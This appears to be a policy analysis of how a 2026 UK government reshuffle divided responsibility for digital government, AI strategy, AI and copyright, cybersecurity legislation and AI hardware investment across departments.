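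Ministers said the savings from cancelling the digital ID scheme would help pay for a tax cut on household electricity bills. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) gives the projected cost as £1.8 billion over three years, or £600 million a year, which is about £20 a year per household. But Ball reports that Darren Jones, a former minister, said the scheme had never been costed. If earlier ministers had not set the money aside, cancelling the scheme would have freed much less than £1.8 billion.

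Burnham cancelled the national ID scheme but not the technology it would have used. GDS already had a single sign-in for government services (GOV.UK One Login), an app and a digital wallet for official documents. Murray had told MPs that a digital driving licence was coming. These products let people prove facts about themselves when they choose to, without a national ID.

Burnham moved digital identity policy to DCMS along with GDS, which put policy and technology in the same department after nine months apart. For public sector AI, he put policy and technology in separate departments.

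### GDS at DCMS

GDS said that its "mission remains unchanged" after the move. Christine Bellamy stayed in charge of its digital products, and Middleton stayed in charge of digital transformation. Susannah Storey, the permanent secretary above them, also knows the subject. Markson notes that she was director general for digital and media at DCMS from 2019 to 2023, before Sunak took the digital brief away from that department.

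The government has had no chief digital officer since Joanna Davinson left in September 2025. Starmer's government chose not to replace her and made leading the digital profession part of a permanent secretary's job. Storey now leads the profession while running a department that is also responsible for broadcasting, sport and online safety.

GDS had more money to bring with it than a year earlier. Horton (2026), in *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform*, reports that DSIT's 2026–27 budget gave GDS an extra £117.2 million.

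Its existing projects have continued. In September it began introducing passkeys to One Login, which has more than 23 million users. Passkeys let people sign in with a face, fingerprint or PIN instead of a password. In October it invited registered identity-checking companies to apply to test their services with the government's wallet. By early November people had downloaded more than 23,000 digital Veteran Cards, which went live in October 2025. That is only about one for every hundred of Britain's roughly two million veterans, which suggests that a voluntary digital ID would also have spread slowly.

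GDS has also adapted to Burnham's interests. In September it published a post on how digital services and AI could support devolution, and it organised a summit on the subject in Birmingham for 9 December.

Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball in July that she expected big plans for digital public services to "recede" while DCMS concentrated on online safety. The autumn's releases don't really test this, because GDS had probably started work on most of them before the move. A better sign will be whether DCMS wins money for new projects. The administrative changeover was still incomplete in early December, when GDS's page directed journalists to DSIT's press office.

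### What MPs found about digital spending

The June report by Onwurah's committee is the most detailed recent assessment of digital government. MPs wrote it while GDS was still in DSIT, so the division can't have caused the problems it criticises. They concluded that the government had no clear plan for the "truly digital state" it had promised, and called its claim of £45 billion in annual savings an example of hype.

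The public sector spends about £26 billion a year on digital technology, according to a summary of the report, Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026). Contractors earn around three times as much as civil servants and account for 40% of staffing costs. Laura Gilbert, who used to run i.AI, told the committee that digital expertise in government was far below the standard in industry. She said the people in charge of technical projects had often been "the director general of something else".

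The MPs wanted GDS to make every department publish its digital spending each year. They wanted at least 75% of that spending to come from day-to-day budgets by the end of the current spending period, up from less than half. Departments often pay for technology as a one-off investment, but a digital service needs constant maintenance and improvement. The MPs also recommended appointing a chief digital officer with the rank of permanent secretary.

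The government's response was due on 20 July, the day Burnham abolished DSIT. The Science and Technology Committee published its reaction on 22 October in *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). Ministers had told the MPs that they could not publish annual figures because the government's financial systems didn't allow it, but that they would consider how to improve this "over time".

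This is a serious problem for the Cabinet Office's new job. If ministers don't know what departments spend on technology, they will find it hard to show whether AI has saved money or to notice when several departments are paying for nearly the same tool.

Ministers accepted some other recommendations. They agreed to write a strategy for reducing dependence on a few large suppliers, partly by building skills inside government and using more open standards. They also promised a plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce to replace outdated computer systems. The most contentious contract was for the health service's Federated Data Platform. Ministers gave more detail about which engineers can see the platform's data, but would not say whether they would use a break clause to end the contract with its American supplier, Palantir.

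Old systems and closed contracts are obstacles to the letters tool in the illustration, which has to look up the writer's case to draft a useful reply. If the records are in a 30-year-old database, or a supplier charges for every connection to them, the tool could be limited to acknowledging letters, however good its language model is.

### Romeo's lecture and the Frontier Teams

At the London School of Economics on 10 November, with Burnham and Haigh in the audience, Romeo gave her fullest account of how the civil service should change. In a May message on the Civil Service (2026) blog, she had told officials that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation, as well as the defining challenge".

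In the lecture *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, Romeo (2026) recalled her first week as a civil servant in 2000. The facilities team gave her an office with six chairs with arms, then discovered she was a grade too junior for them. By the end of her second day, they had replaced them with four chairs without arms. She told the story to show how rules with a sensible purpose can end in wasted effort. She said the civil service of tomorrow "must look very different from the Service of today".

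She also mentioned the Carltona principle, from a 1943 court case, under which an official's decision legally counts as the minister's own. It isn't obvious that this extends to a decision by a computer. A department that wanted AI to decide cases, and not just draft letters, would probably need an official to take responsibility for each decision unless an Act of Parliament provided otherwise.

She mainly proposed small "Frontier Teams" inside departments, allowed to redesign services and the internal processes behind them instead of just automating existing tasks. She made "appropriate guardrails" the overriding principle. This account comes from *What the Cabinet Secretary’s new Frontier Teams will need* by Tom Loosemore (2026), a co-founder of GDS who agreed with almost all of the lecture. He wants the teams to be able to recruit experts from several disciplines and release services on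 their own authority. He also wants them to study how people's AI agents use government services, because he expects software to increasingly fill in forms for people. He warned the teams not to spend a new £50 million AI fund from the Budget on "a chatbot here and a copilot licence there".

Loosemore had recently tried this way of working himself. Britain's 361 bin-collecting councils each publish their collection days differently, so he used AI to build one website that brings them together. He found that the AI could produce a clear and accessible site quickly because it could use the GOV.UK Design System, a free collection of page designs and code that people in government had spent years testing.

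GDS maintains that design system, so the Cabinet Office's Frontier Teams will depend on work by staff at DCMS. The teams will also need permission to question the tasks they are given. With the 20,000 letters, for example, a team might find that half the writers only wanted to know when they would get a decision. It could then put the answer online so that people wouldn't need to write.

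## Who is responsible for AI and copyright

Narayan's job at DSIT had included responsibility for the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), and the trade press noticed that his new one did not. On 21 July, World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* reported new calls for IP to be better represented at the heart of government. The day before, the magazine had published IP organisations' wish list for Burnham, which included protections against AI and more power for the IP minister.

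The IPO went to BIST with most of DSIT's other public bodies, but the government did not officially confirm the minister responsible for it for another month. On 21 August, the UK government's *New Minister with responsibility for IP* (2026) named Chris McDonald, the science minister, whose brief also covers UKRI and the Met Office. He spent 20 years in the steel industry before entering Parliament, according to *Government announces new IP Minister* (2026), a notice from CITMA, the professional body for trade mark attorneys.

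McDonald is the 14th person to serve as IP minister since 2010, according to CITMA's list. The previous three were also AI ministers, so a single junior minister had to weigh the interests of AI developers against those of writers, musicians and artists. Burnham's reshuffle gave AI and IP to different people.

### What the law allows

The dispute is about whether AI developers may train their models on protected works without asking or paying. As IP minister, Narayan explained in a written answer in October 2025 that copying protected material in the UK infringes copyright unless the copier has a licence or an exception applies (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

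The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes several kinds of copying in AI training, in the order they happen. Someone first collects text or images, usually from the internet. The developer downloads them, which makes a copy, and then cleans and compresses them, which may make more. Even a heavily compressed drawing of a cartoon mouse is still legally a copy if it keeps the features that made the drawing original.

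Training, the next stage, is harder to classify. A model adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, slightly in response to each example. Google told the government that the result is a network of "learned relationships", not a database of works. Many rights holders disagree, and models do sometimes memorise material that appears often in their training data. The Publishers Association pointed to a model that had reproduced text from a Harry Potter novel word for word. A court in Munich held that song lyrics in a model's output were evidence that the model had memorised them.

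Developers cite two narrow exceptions in British law, one for temporary copies and one for data mining in non-commercial research. A company that downloaded a million novels to a UK server to train a commercial model would almost certainly need licences.

The largest developers, however, told the government that they train their models abroad, usually in the United States, and a country's copyright law applies only to copying that happens there. In the US they rely on "fair use", a defence that courts assess case by case, and rights holders have brought more than 70 lawsuits there. The EU permits commercial data mining unless the rights holder opts out, and Japan and Singapore also have exceptions that can cover AI training. Australia ruled out such an exception in October 2025.

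British law therefore gives a British novelist little help against a model trained in California. It affects small British companies more, because they often train foreign models further on specialist material. They can't easily move that work overseas, so they need licences that a larger competitor may be able to avoid. This is awkward for Narayan, who wants Britain to depend less on American AI.

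### Getty's case against Stability AI

On 4 November 2025, the High Court gave the only British judgment on the subject, in a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. British law restricts importing and dealing in "infringing copies", including some made abroad. The judge accepted that a trained model could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained or reproduced a protected work. Getty had no evidence that Stable Diffusion did, so it lost on this point.

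Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. If the judges take a wider view of what an infringing copy is, companies that offer foreign-trained models in Britain could become liable, and ministers would have to respond quickly. But the case can't settle everything, as Pinsent Masons points out in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty dropped many of its most interesting claims at trial (DLA Piper, 2026).

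### The opt-out proposal

Starmer's government tried to settle the question with a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It offered four options:

- leave the law alone
- strengthen copyright so that developers need a licence in every case
- create a broad exception for data mining, with no opt-out
- create a broad exception, but let rights holders opt out and make developers disclose more about their training material

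Ministers preferred the last option and presented it as a compromise that would give developers legal access to good material and give creators more control and a chance to be paid.

Most of the 11,520 responses rejected the exception. Creative businesses and artists objected that it would let developers learn from their work for free and then compete with them. They also thought an opt-out would be impractical. A photographer can put a notice on her own website, but she can't do much about the copies of her pictures on her clients' sites. Many creators saw no need for a new law, because image libraries, publishers and record labels were already selling licences to AI companies.

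Many AI developers wanted an exception, but some disliked this one too. They said it would be more restrictive than the rules in competing countries, so it would give nobody a reason to train models in Britain.

Many people sent versions of campaigners' template letters, so the number of responses is a better measure of how well the creative industries had organised than of public opinion. The government had proposed a compromise that its main opponents hated and even its intended beneficiaries didn't much want.

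### The fight over the Data (Use and Access) Act

While the consultation was open, the argument spread to a bill on other subjects, such as digital identity checks and a map of underground pipes and cables. Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, wanted the bill to force AI developers to reveal which copyright works they had used. Another peer summarised her case as "what you cannot see, you cannot enforce". A novelist who suspects a company has copied her book has little chance of proving it without the company's records.

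The Lords backed Kidron, the Commons removed her amendments, and the bill went back and forth between the two Houses in May and June 2025. The debates are in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. Ministers said it was too early to legislate on transparency alone and that her plan would favour one sector over another. They also invoked financial privilege, the Commons' right to have the last word on public money. Kidron then proposed a weaker version that only required ministers to make a statement and produce a draft bill. When that failed too, Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, proposed requiring developers to identify the works they used and how they got them, unless they had a licence.

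Lord Clement-Jones supported both of them. He chaired a society that collects royalties for authors, and declared this interest each time. He pointed out that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had called existing copyright law "very certain" but also "not fit for purpose". Viscount Camrose, who had been Sunak's AI minister and now spoke for the Conservative opposition, called the government's handling of the matter "reprehensible". He also said the Lords should eventually give way to the elected House of Commons.

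Parliament passed the Act on 19 June 2025 without a transparency duty. Kidron's side got only requirements for the government to assess the economic impact of its four options (section 135) and to report on the use of copyright works in AI development (section 136). Ministers had nine months to produce the report (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*).

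### The government's position when Burnham took office

DSIT and the culture department published the report on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed. They dropped the opt-out as their preferred policy and did not choose another. Kendall promised that there would be no reform until ministers were confident it would work for both creators and the economy.

The reversal was partly political, but the evidence was also thin. Ministers admitted they didn't know whether a looser law would bring much AI investment to Britain, since developers could still prefer countries with even looser ones. They also didn't know how much an exception would damage the market for licences. The UK government's accompanying economic assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offered only "an illustration of the likely costs and benefits".

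Kendall did announce four pieces of further work, which SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026) lists:

- a consultation in the summer on digital replicas, meaning AI imitations of a person's face or voice
- a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn
- a review of how creators can control the use of their work online, including best practice on transparency
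- a working group on helping independent and smaller creative organisations to license their work

She ruled out a new regulator for AI and copyright. The government also proposed to abolish an unusual British rule from 1988 that gives copyright to computer-made works with no human author. It would keep the rule only if evidence emerged that the rule was useful. Works that people create with AI's help would keep their protection.

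This was still the government's position on 20 July, and two of Kendall's four promises had deadlines that fell within Burnham's first few months.

### Three departments

Copyright and AI now involve three departments instead of two.

| Subject | Before 20 July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright law and the IPO | DSIT | BIST, under McDonald |
| AI policy and support for AI companies | DSIT | BIST, under Narayan |
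| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office, under Narayan |
| Creative industries | Culture department | DCMS, under Ian Murray |
| Online safety, including abusive deepfakes | DSIT | DCMS, under Murray |

The change is smaller than it looks. The creative industries already had to make their case through a department that didn't control copyright. BIST is responsible for both copyright and AI policy, so Jonathan Reynolds can settle a disagreement between McDonald and Narayan much as Kendall could settle one inside DSIT.

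Creators might even gain from having an IP minister who isn't also responsible for the success of AI. But McDonald's full title, Minister for Science, Innovation and Investment, doesn't suggest an obvious advocate for songwriters, and he has to divide his time between copyright, UKRI's budget and his work at the health department. Narayan can raise AI in cabinet himself, while Reynolds and Lisa Nandy would have to speak for the other interests on copyright.

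A transparency duty like Kidron's would test the arrangement. McDonald's officials at the IPO would probably draft it. Narayan might worry about the burden on British start-ups, while musicians and publishers would press Nandy to make it strict. If the duty conflicted with the national AI strategy, Louise Haigh would also have an interest. None of these ministers could overrule the others, and Burnham abolished the cabinet committee on digital and technology, where they might have settled the matter.

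It is even harder to say which department is responsible for digital replicas. Copyright in a recording covers that particular recording, so an AI imitation of a singer's voice performing a new song may not infringe it. Campaigners want a "personality right", which would let people control the use of their own face, voice and likeness. This right would belong with the IPO in BIST if ministers treat it as intellectual property, or with online safety in DCMS if they treat it as protection from abuse.

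### August to December 2026

Creative groups were lobbying the new government within weeks. On 17 August, the Labour peer Keeley (2026) made the case for musicians in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*, so pressure was also coming from Burnham's own party.

The new government's fullest statement came ten days later, in answer to a petition. Phelan's *Protect creators' rights* called for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyright works they train on, and more than 10,000 people had signed it, enough to oblige ministers to respond. BIST wrote the reply, which is good evidence that it leads on copyright. Officials said they were considering a statutory duty as part of the review of creator control, and wanted to find out what information would help creators and what developers could reasonably provide. Otherwise they repeated the March position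 almost unchanged.

On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to ask Murray who was in charge, saying it "remains unclear which minister and department have lead responsibility" (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). DCMS had said only that it would work with other departments. The official notices indicate that McDonald is responsible for copyright law, but they don't specify who leads when copyright conflicts with AI strategy, or who is responsible for replicas and labelling.

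Her other questions were mostly about the promises made in March. The consultation on digital replicas, due in the summer, had not started. She asked what progress ministers had made in setting up the labelling taskforce, whether its interim report would still appear in the autumn, and when they would publish the review of creator control. She also asked how DCMS was making sure the government's AI strategy took account of creators. She requested answers by 30 October, but Murray does not appear to have published a reply.

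The reorganisation does not explain all of this. Kendall's department did not start the consultation on replicas in the four months after the March report, although summer had barely begun when the department closed. But moving the work to new departments can't have helped, and a missed deadline is easier to overlook when nobody is sure which department was responsible for it.

Performers have directed most of their demands at Nandy, including Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, a petition from the actors' union Equity. At the Labour conference on 30 September, she promised to tackle abusive and non-consensual images online. Equity (2026) welcomed this the same day but also asked for personality rights. The union's general secretary, Paul Fleming, argued that performers are especially exposed because recordings of their work are so widely available. Nandy's promise would do more for an actor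 whose face appears in a fake sexual video than for one whose voice is used in an advert she never recorded.

Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen were among the actors who signed an open letter from Equity making the same demand, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026). The letter came on 30 November, when ministers had still not announced any change to copyright law or a new right over a person's likeness.

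## Who is responsible for cybersecurity

The internal list of transfers that DSIT confirmed to Computer Weekly assigned cybersecurity to DCMS. But cybersecurity covers three jobs, and DSIT did only two of them.

DSIT protected the government's own systems, such as tax records and the websites where people apply for benefits. It also regulated essential services like electricity and hospitals, so that the organisations running them would protect themselves. It did not handle national defence, which means tracking hostile states and criminal gangs, warning their likely targets and helping the victims of serious attacks. Most of that work falls to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which answers to the foreign secretary.

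| Job | Before 20 July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting government systems | GDS in DSIT, under Liz Kendall | Almost certainly GDS in DCMS, under Lisa Nandy |
| Regulating essential services and their suppliers | DSIT for law and policy, under Kendall; separate regulators for enforcement | DCMS for law and policy, under Nandy; the same regulators |
| National defence against attacks | NCSC, under the foreign secretary | NCSC, under the foreign secretary |

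The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, doesn't mention the NCSC, and there is no sign that its position changed.

### The government's own systems

The Cabinet Office was responsible for government and public sector cybersecurity until 3 June 2025, when Starmer told Parliament he was moving this responsibility to DSIT with immediate effect. He wanted the security specialists to work within GDS, alongside the people who build digital services. That makes sense, because it is usually cheaper to fix a weakness while designing a service than after millions of people have started using it.

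Burnham moved GDS to DCMS about 13 months later. The security specialists almost certainly went with it, because the fact sheet lists no separate destination for them and ministers don't appear to have announced one since.

Those responsible for cybersecurity have a difficult job. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that Michael Brunton-Spall, a deputy director at the Government Cyber Unit, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that government and the wider public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". In its report, published on 16 November 2026, the committee called the government complacent. The Cabinet Office replied for the government, even though DCMS now has most of the cybersecurity work. That may only be because the report also covered other threats, such as damage to undersea cables.

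A minister wrote to MPs in February that the government would be "held to equivalent cyber security requirements" to those in its new cybersecurity bill. TheyWorkForYou (2026) records the objection that Parliament would have no effective legal means of checking this. Critics proposed making ministers report to Parliament every year on the government's own defences. Martin notes that the bill still leaves out most of the public sector. Under the bill, a water company could be fined for neglecting its security, while a government department would mainly have to explain itself to MPs.

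### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would do

DCMS also took over the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which would update regulations from 2018. According to the government's speech to the Lords on 14 July, in Westminster Brief, those regulations cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services. The government said the regulations had fallen out of date.

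MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) lists three additions:

- data centres
- managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT systems
- critical suppliers to the services that the rules cover

The Bill would also cover some companies that adjust electricity use to help balance the grid.

The additions are mostly suppliers because an attacker who breaks into one supplier can often reach its customers too. If a criminal gang breaks into a company that runs the computers of a dozen hospitals, the gang can use the company's access to the hospitals' systems, even if the hospitals have good defences of their own.

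Under the Bill, the company would have to notify its regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of becoming aware of the attack and send them a fuller report within 72 hours. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the company would then have to work out which customers the attack had probably harmed, tell them, and keep them informed. It would have to report some serious intrusions even if the hospitals' computers kept working. This matters because attackers may spend weeks inside a network before they do any visible damage.

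Regulators could impose larger fines for serious breaches, based on a company's turnover, according to Out-Law's *UK cabinet changes ‘could disrupt cyber security legislation’*. A very large company might find a fixed fine cheaper than replacing its old systems, but a fine based on turnover rises with the company's size, so it is harder to treat as a running cost.

Peers disagreed about how much companies should report. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal from Baroness Neville-Jones to require reports only of events "likely to have" an adverse effect, instead of any event capable of having one. Baroness Harding wanted more reporting, including a final report within a month of the full notification. The government proposed a smaller extension, under which companies deciding whether to report an incident would have to consider any compromised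 data about the service as well as data about its users.

### Too many regulators, or too few companies?

Twelve regulators would enforce the rules, each in its own sector. Lord Birt, a former head of the BBC, told the Lords it was "preposterous" to expect all twelve to acquire and maintain the necessary expertise. He wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience covering the public and private sectors.

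Stuart Davey of the law firm Pinsent Masons, which publishes Out-Law, thought this overlooked what the regulators had learned since 2018. A water regulator knows which pumps matter, and many sector regulators now have their own cybersecurity teams. He also warned that reports from every sector could overwhelm a single body. But he accepted that the regulators could share more of what they learn, which would help in the hospital example, where the IT company and the hospitals may have different regulators.

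Other critics thought the Bill covered too little. Viscount Colville argued that successful attacks on one or two big supermarket chains could cause a national food supply crisis. Ministers replied that the food industry was so varied that other measures would suit it better. The Bill would still let them add the industry later through secondary legislation, without a new Act. The National Resilience Committee also wanted wider coverage, and more money and staff for the regulators.

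### Progress through Parliament

The Bill had moved slowly before Burnham took office. Martin says it had been in development for more than five years. The government introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025, and MPs passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Peers held their first main debate on 14 July, six days before Burnham abolished the department in charge of it.

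Officials kept working on the Bill over the summer. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on 25 August that the government wanted to add several measures, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. Peers began examining the Bill in detail on 1 September and finished by the middle of the month.

On 19 October the government proposed another amendment to help it find out how cybersecurity incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the details would follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry. The government also planned to limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

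Peers defeated the government twice that month, voting for regular reviews of whether the law was fit for purpose and for a register of foreign powers that pose a cybersecurity threat to Britain. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs voted by 260 to 98 on 24 November to reject Lords Amendment 108. This amendment was probably one of those two changes, because governments normally ask MPs to reject only changes that ministers opposed. The Bill was not yet law, and the Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December.

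### A power for either of two ministers

In the 1 September debate recorded by Westminster Brief, Baroness Lloyd said the Bill lets either a secretary of state or the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster hold one of its powers because there may be future reorganisations.

The power was probably the one to give directions when national security is at risk. A few days earlier, the government had proposed deleting the words "on the Secretary of State" from the Bill's description of that power and adding a clause on who would hold functions under that part of the Bill.

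The standard wording, "the Secretary of State", would not cover every reorganisation, because the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, who usually runs the Cabinet Office, is not always a secretary of state. Louise Haigh, who holds the post now, is also First Secretary of State, but her successor may not be. If a future prime minister moved cybersecurity back to the Cabinet Office, the minister there might be unable to use the power without a change in the law.

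Lloyd's explanation is therefore convincing as a reason for the wording. Responsibility for government cybersecurity had apparently moved twice in under 14 months, so another move was plausible. But a company could not tell from the Act which of the two ministers to expect an order from. The government would have to make that clear separately, preferably before an emergency.

### The Investment Security Unit

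Burnham also moved the Investment Security Unit from the Cabinet Office to BIST. Its work overlaps with cybersecurity because a hostile state could gain access to a British company's systems by buying the company instead of hacking it. If a foreign investor wanted to buy the hospitals' IT provider, for example, the unit could examine the purchase, and ministers could block it or attach conditions, such as allowing only staff in Britain to access patients' records.

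BIST knows more about companies and investment than the Cabinet Office does. But Jonathan Reynolds is now responsible both for attracting investment and for stopping some of it, so he may find it harder to refuse a large investor than a minister mainly concerned with security would.

BIST also has a role in cybersecurity, because it helps the British industry, which DCMS develops, to sell abroad. When Starmer moved most defence export work to the Ministry of Defence in 2025, he left security and cyber exports with the business department.

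### What specialists feared

James Morris, who runs the cybersecurity think tank CSBR, warned in July that the reshuffle could stall the Bill, and thought that dividing responsibilities might make cybersecurity regulation lose focus. Malcolm Dowden, a technology specialist at Pinsent Masons, worried about continuity in the team working on the Bill. He pointed out that the government had planned to consult on important details over the summer, and that its timetable for implementing the law already ran into 2029.

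Detailed scrutiny of the Bill in the Lords began in September, as Dowden had expected, and by late November the two Houses were settling their remaining differences. But Martin reported on 16 November that the National Cyber Action Plan, the government's strategy for defending the wider economy, had been delayed and was still to come. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to the reshuffle.

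There is less evidence about staff. In a September newsletter from DCMS (2026), Rod Latham, the department's director of cybersecurity, told companies that his team had moved from DSIT. The team had brought its people and funding with it, according to the newsletter. DCMS would be unlikely to publicise resignations in an official newsletter, but Latham and Lloyd had both stayed. Ian Murray, who opened the first main Commons debate on the Bill in January, also moved to DCMS. Narayan had spoken for the Bill too, but cybersecurity is not among his new duties.

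Latham's team has also continued its voluntary schemes. Organisations earned 61,430 certificates under Cyber Essentials, which sets basic security standards, in the year to June 2026, up from 59,090 in the year to March. More than 140 firms had signed a pledge to make cybersecurity a responsibility of their boards and to require Cyber Essentials in their supply chains. Most of this happened before the move, so it is not much of a test of DCMS. There were small signs of disruption, as the newsletter invited companies to an online meeting about the changes and got BIST's name wrong.

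A serious attack would test whether the division has made it less clear who is in charge. In the hospital example, the NCSC would help to contain the attack and the company's regulator would investigate its security. Health ministers would deal with cancelled operations, and Nandy would answer for the law. The Cabinet Office would normally coordinate them if the attack became a national emergency. The arrangement would not have been much simpler in early July, when Kendall would have answered for the law instead of Nandy.

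The change would matter more if the gang had used AI to break in. Kendall was responsible for both cybersecurity law and AISI, which studies how well AI models can hack. Nandy is now responsible for the law, while AISI is in the Cabinet Office under Haigh and Narayan. All three will need to work together on the government's October amendment about AI incidents, because DCMS is in charge of the Bill but many of the government's experts on AI-assisted hacking work for AISI.

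## AI investment and growth policy

Burnham inherited several large programmes to build an AI industry in Britain, and his ministers have kept the main ones. They have added money, much of it for security, and now present the whole effort as a way to rebuild the country's industrial strength.

### The inherited programmes

The oldest of these policies is the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Matt Clifford wrote and Starmer's government endorsed in January 2025. In that year's spending review, ministers planned to spend more than £2 billion on it, according to Pinsent Masons. They wanted to make the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers, twenty times larger, and promised up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit.

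By June 2026, companies had confirmed a much larger sum, £28 billion, for investment in AI Growth Zones, according to the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). But this is private money for data centres, and much of it will be spent on foreign chips.

Ministers planned to launch the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 at Wayve, a British company that develops software for self-driving cars (UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*). The Sovereign AI unit can also offer companies computing time.

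Kendall published the AI hardware plan in June, six weeks before DSIT closed. Ministers valued it at over £1.1 billion, and five items add up to almost exactly that:

- £750 million for a new supercomputer that combines several kinds of chip
- up to £150 million from the British Business Bank for a venture capital fund
- £120 million for developing and testing new hardware
- £80 million for skills
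- £18 million for research into more secure hardware

About two-thirds of the plan's funding is for a single computer, including the £400 million for buying new chips. The venture fund is the British Business Bank's largest fund investment so far. Playground Global, an American firm, leads the fund and is opening its first office outside the United States to do so. Britain may need the firm's expertise, but relying on an American firm is an odd way to start a plan meant to make the country less dependent on others.

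Most of the skills money pays for university study. The government planned to raise the number of undergraduate bursaries in subjects like electronic engineering from 300 in 2025–26 to 400 the next year and 500 the year after. It also promised a £12 million doctoral training centre in chip design and funding for 500 more PhD students.

### Who runs each part

The table follows the division of Narayan's duties between his two departments.

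| Programme | Amount | Who runs it now |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AI strategy | No separate figure | AI Taskforce, with the Cabinet Office |
| AI Growth Zones | £28 billion, private | BIST |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million, plus £60 million from the autumn Budget | BIST |
| New supercomputer and its chips | £750 million, including £400 million for chips | BIST |
| Hardware venture fund | Up to £150 million | British Business Bank and Playground Global |
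| Semiconductor skills | £80 million | Mainly BIST, with the work and pensions department on apprenticeships |
| AI Economics Institute | No published total | Cabinet Office and Treasury |

No. 10 North directs regional growth policy, but none of these programmes appears to belong to it. That could matter for AI Growth Zones, which change the economy of the areas where the government puts them.

BIST holds most of the budgets, but it doesn't always report publicly on the programmes it runs. It announced a set of chip contracts in early December, and two days later the Cabinet Office published a progress report on the hardware plan that the contracts came from. Narayan's name was on both the announcement and the report.

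### Buying chips before they are ready

The chip contracts are the clearest example so far of the hardware plan in practice. They use an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product before it is on the market. A start-up may need tens of millions of pounds to turn a chip design into working hardware, and investors hesitate to fund it if no customer has placed an order. A government order gives the start-up a definite customer.

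The government wanted chips for inference, which is running a model after it has been trained. Most AI now runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which use a lot of power and give off much heat. A chip designed only for inference might do the same work with less electricity. Some British companies are trying to use light for part of the processing.

On 6 December the government awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). The companies' hardware will go into the AI Research Resource. Ministers expected the contracts to create 450 jobs.

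The June plan had promised these awards for the summer, so they came at least two months late. The reorganisation may have contributed to the delay, but new hardware is often late anyway. Another £250 million of purchases is still to come.

Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* noted that the plan did not require the government to buy from companies based in Britain. All three winners were British, but the next round's winners might not be. The article also noted that several prominent British chip companies have foreign owners. If a foreign company bought Fractile next year and ministers did not use their powers over takeovers, British taxpayers would have helped to pay for foreign-owned technology.

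The possible reward is large, but ministers have been careless in describing it. In August they said the world market for AI chips would reach a trillion dollars in the early 2030s, and 5% of it would bring Britain $50 billion (UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*). In the hardware plan, the trillion-dollar forecast was for the whole semiconductor industry, including the chips in cars and washing machines. If the plan's version is correct, 5% of the AI chip market would be worth less than $50 billion.

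The Cabinet Office's progress report, *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026), counts the chip contracts as "delivered". These contracts made up nearly half of the £300 million, but they were two days old and the companies still have to supply the hardware.

Other parts of the plan are further along. According to the report, 700 undergraduates have bursaries, the number planned for the first two years together. A laboratory for testing inference hardware is already running real workloads on British machines, and Narayan raised its expansion funding from £20 million to £25 million. He also announced £9.8 million for a computer at Durham University that chip companies can use to demonstrate their products to customers. A £3 million schools programme starts in January and should reach at least 30,000 pupils.

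### What the autumn added

Soon after DSIT closed, the Sovereign AI Unit invested in OLIX in early August and, alongside the British Business Bank, in Fractile in November. The government was therefore part-owner of two of the three chip companies when it gave them contracts. Combining investment with contracts could help a promising company grow quickly, but it also gives ministers a financial reason to want the chips to succeed, so an independent test of the hardware would be useful.

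The unit also became a buyer through the Treasury's competition for start-ups, which had grown from £100 million to £180 million by December. The first two contracts went to Doubleword and Arondite (Wraight, 2026, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*). Winners keep the intellectual property in what they develop, so they can sell it to other customers. A second round was due to open on 7 December.

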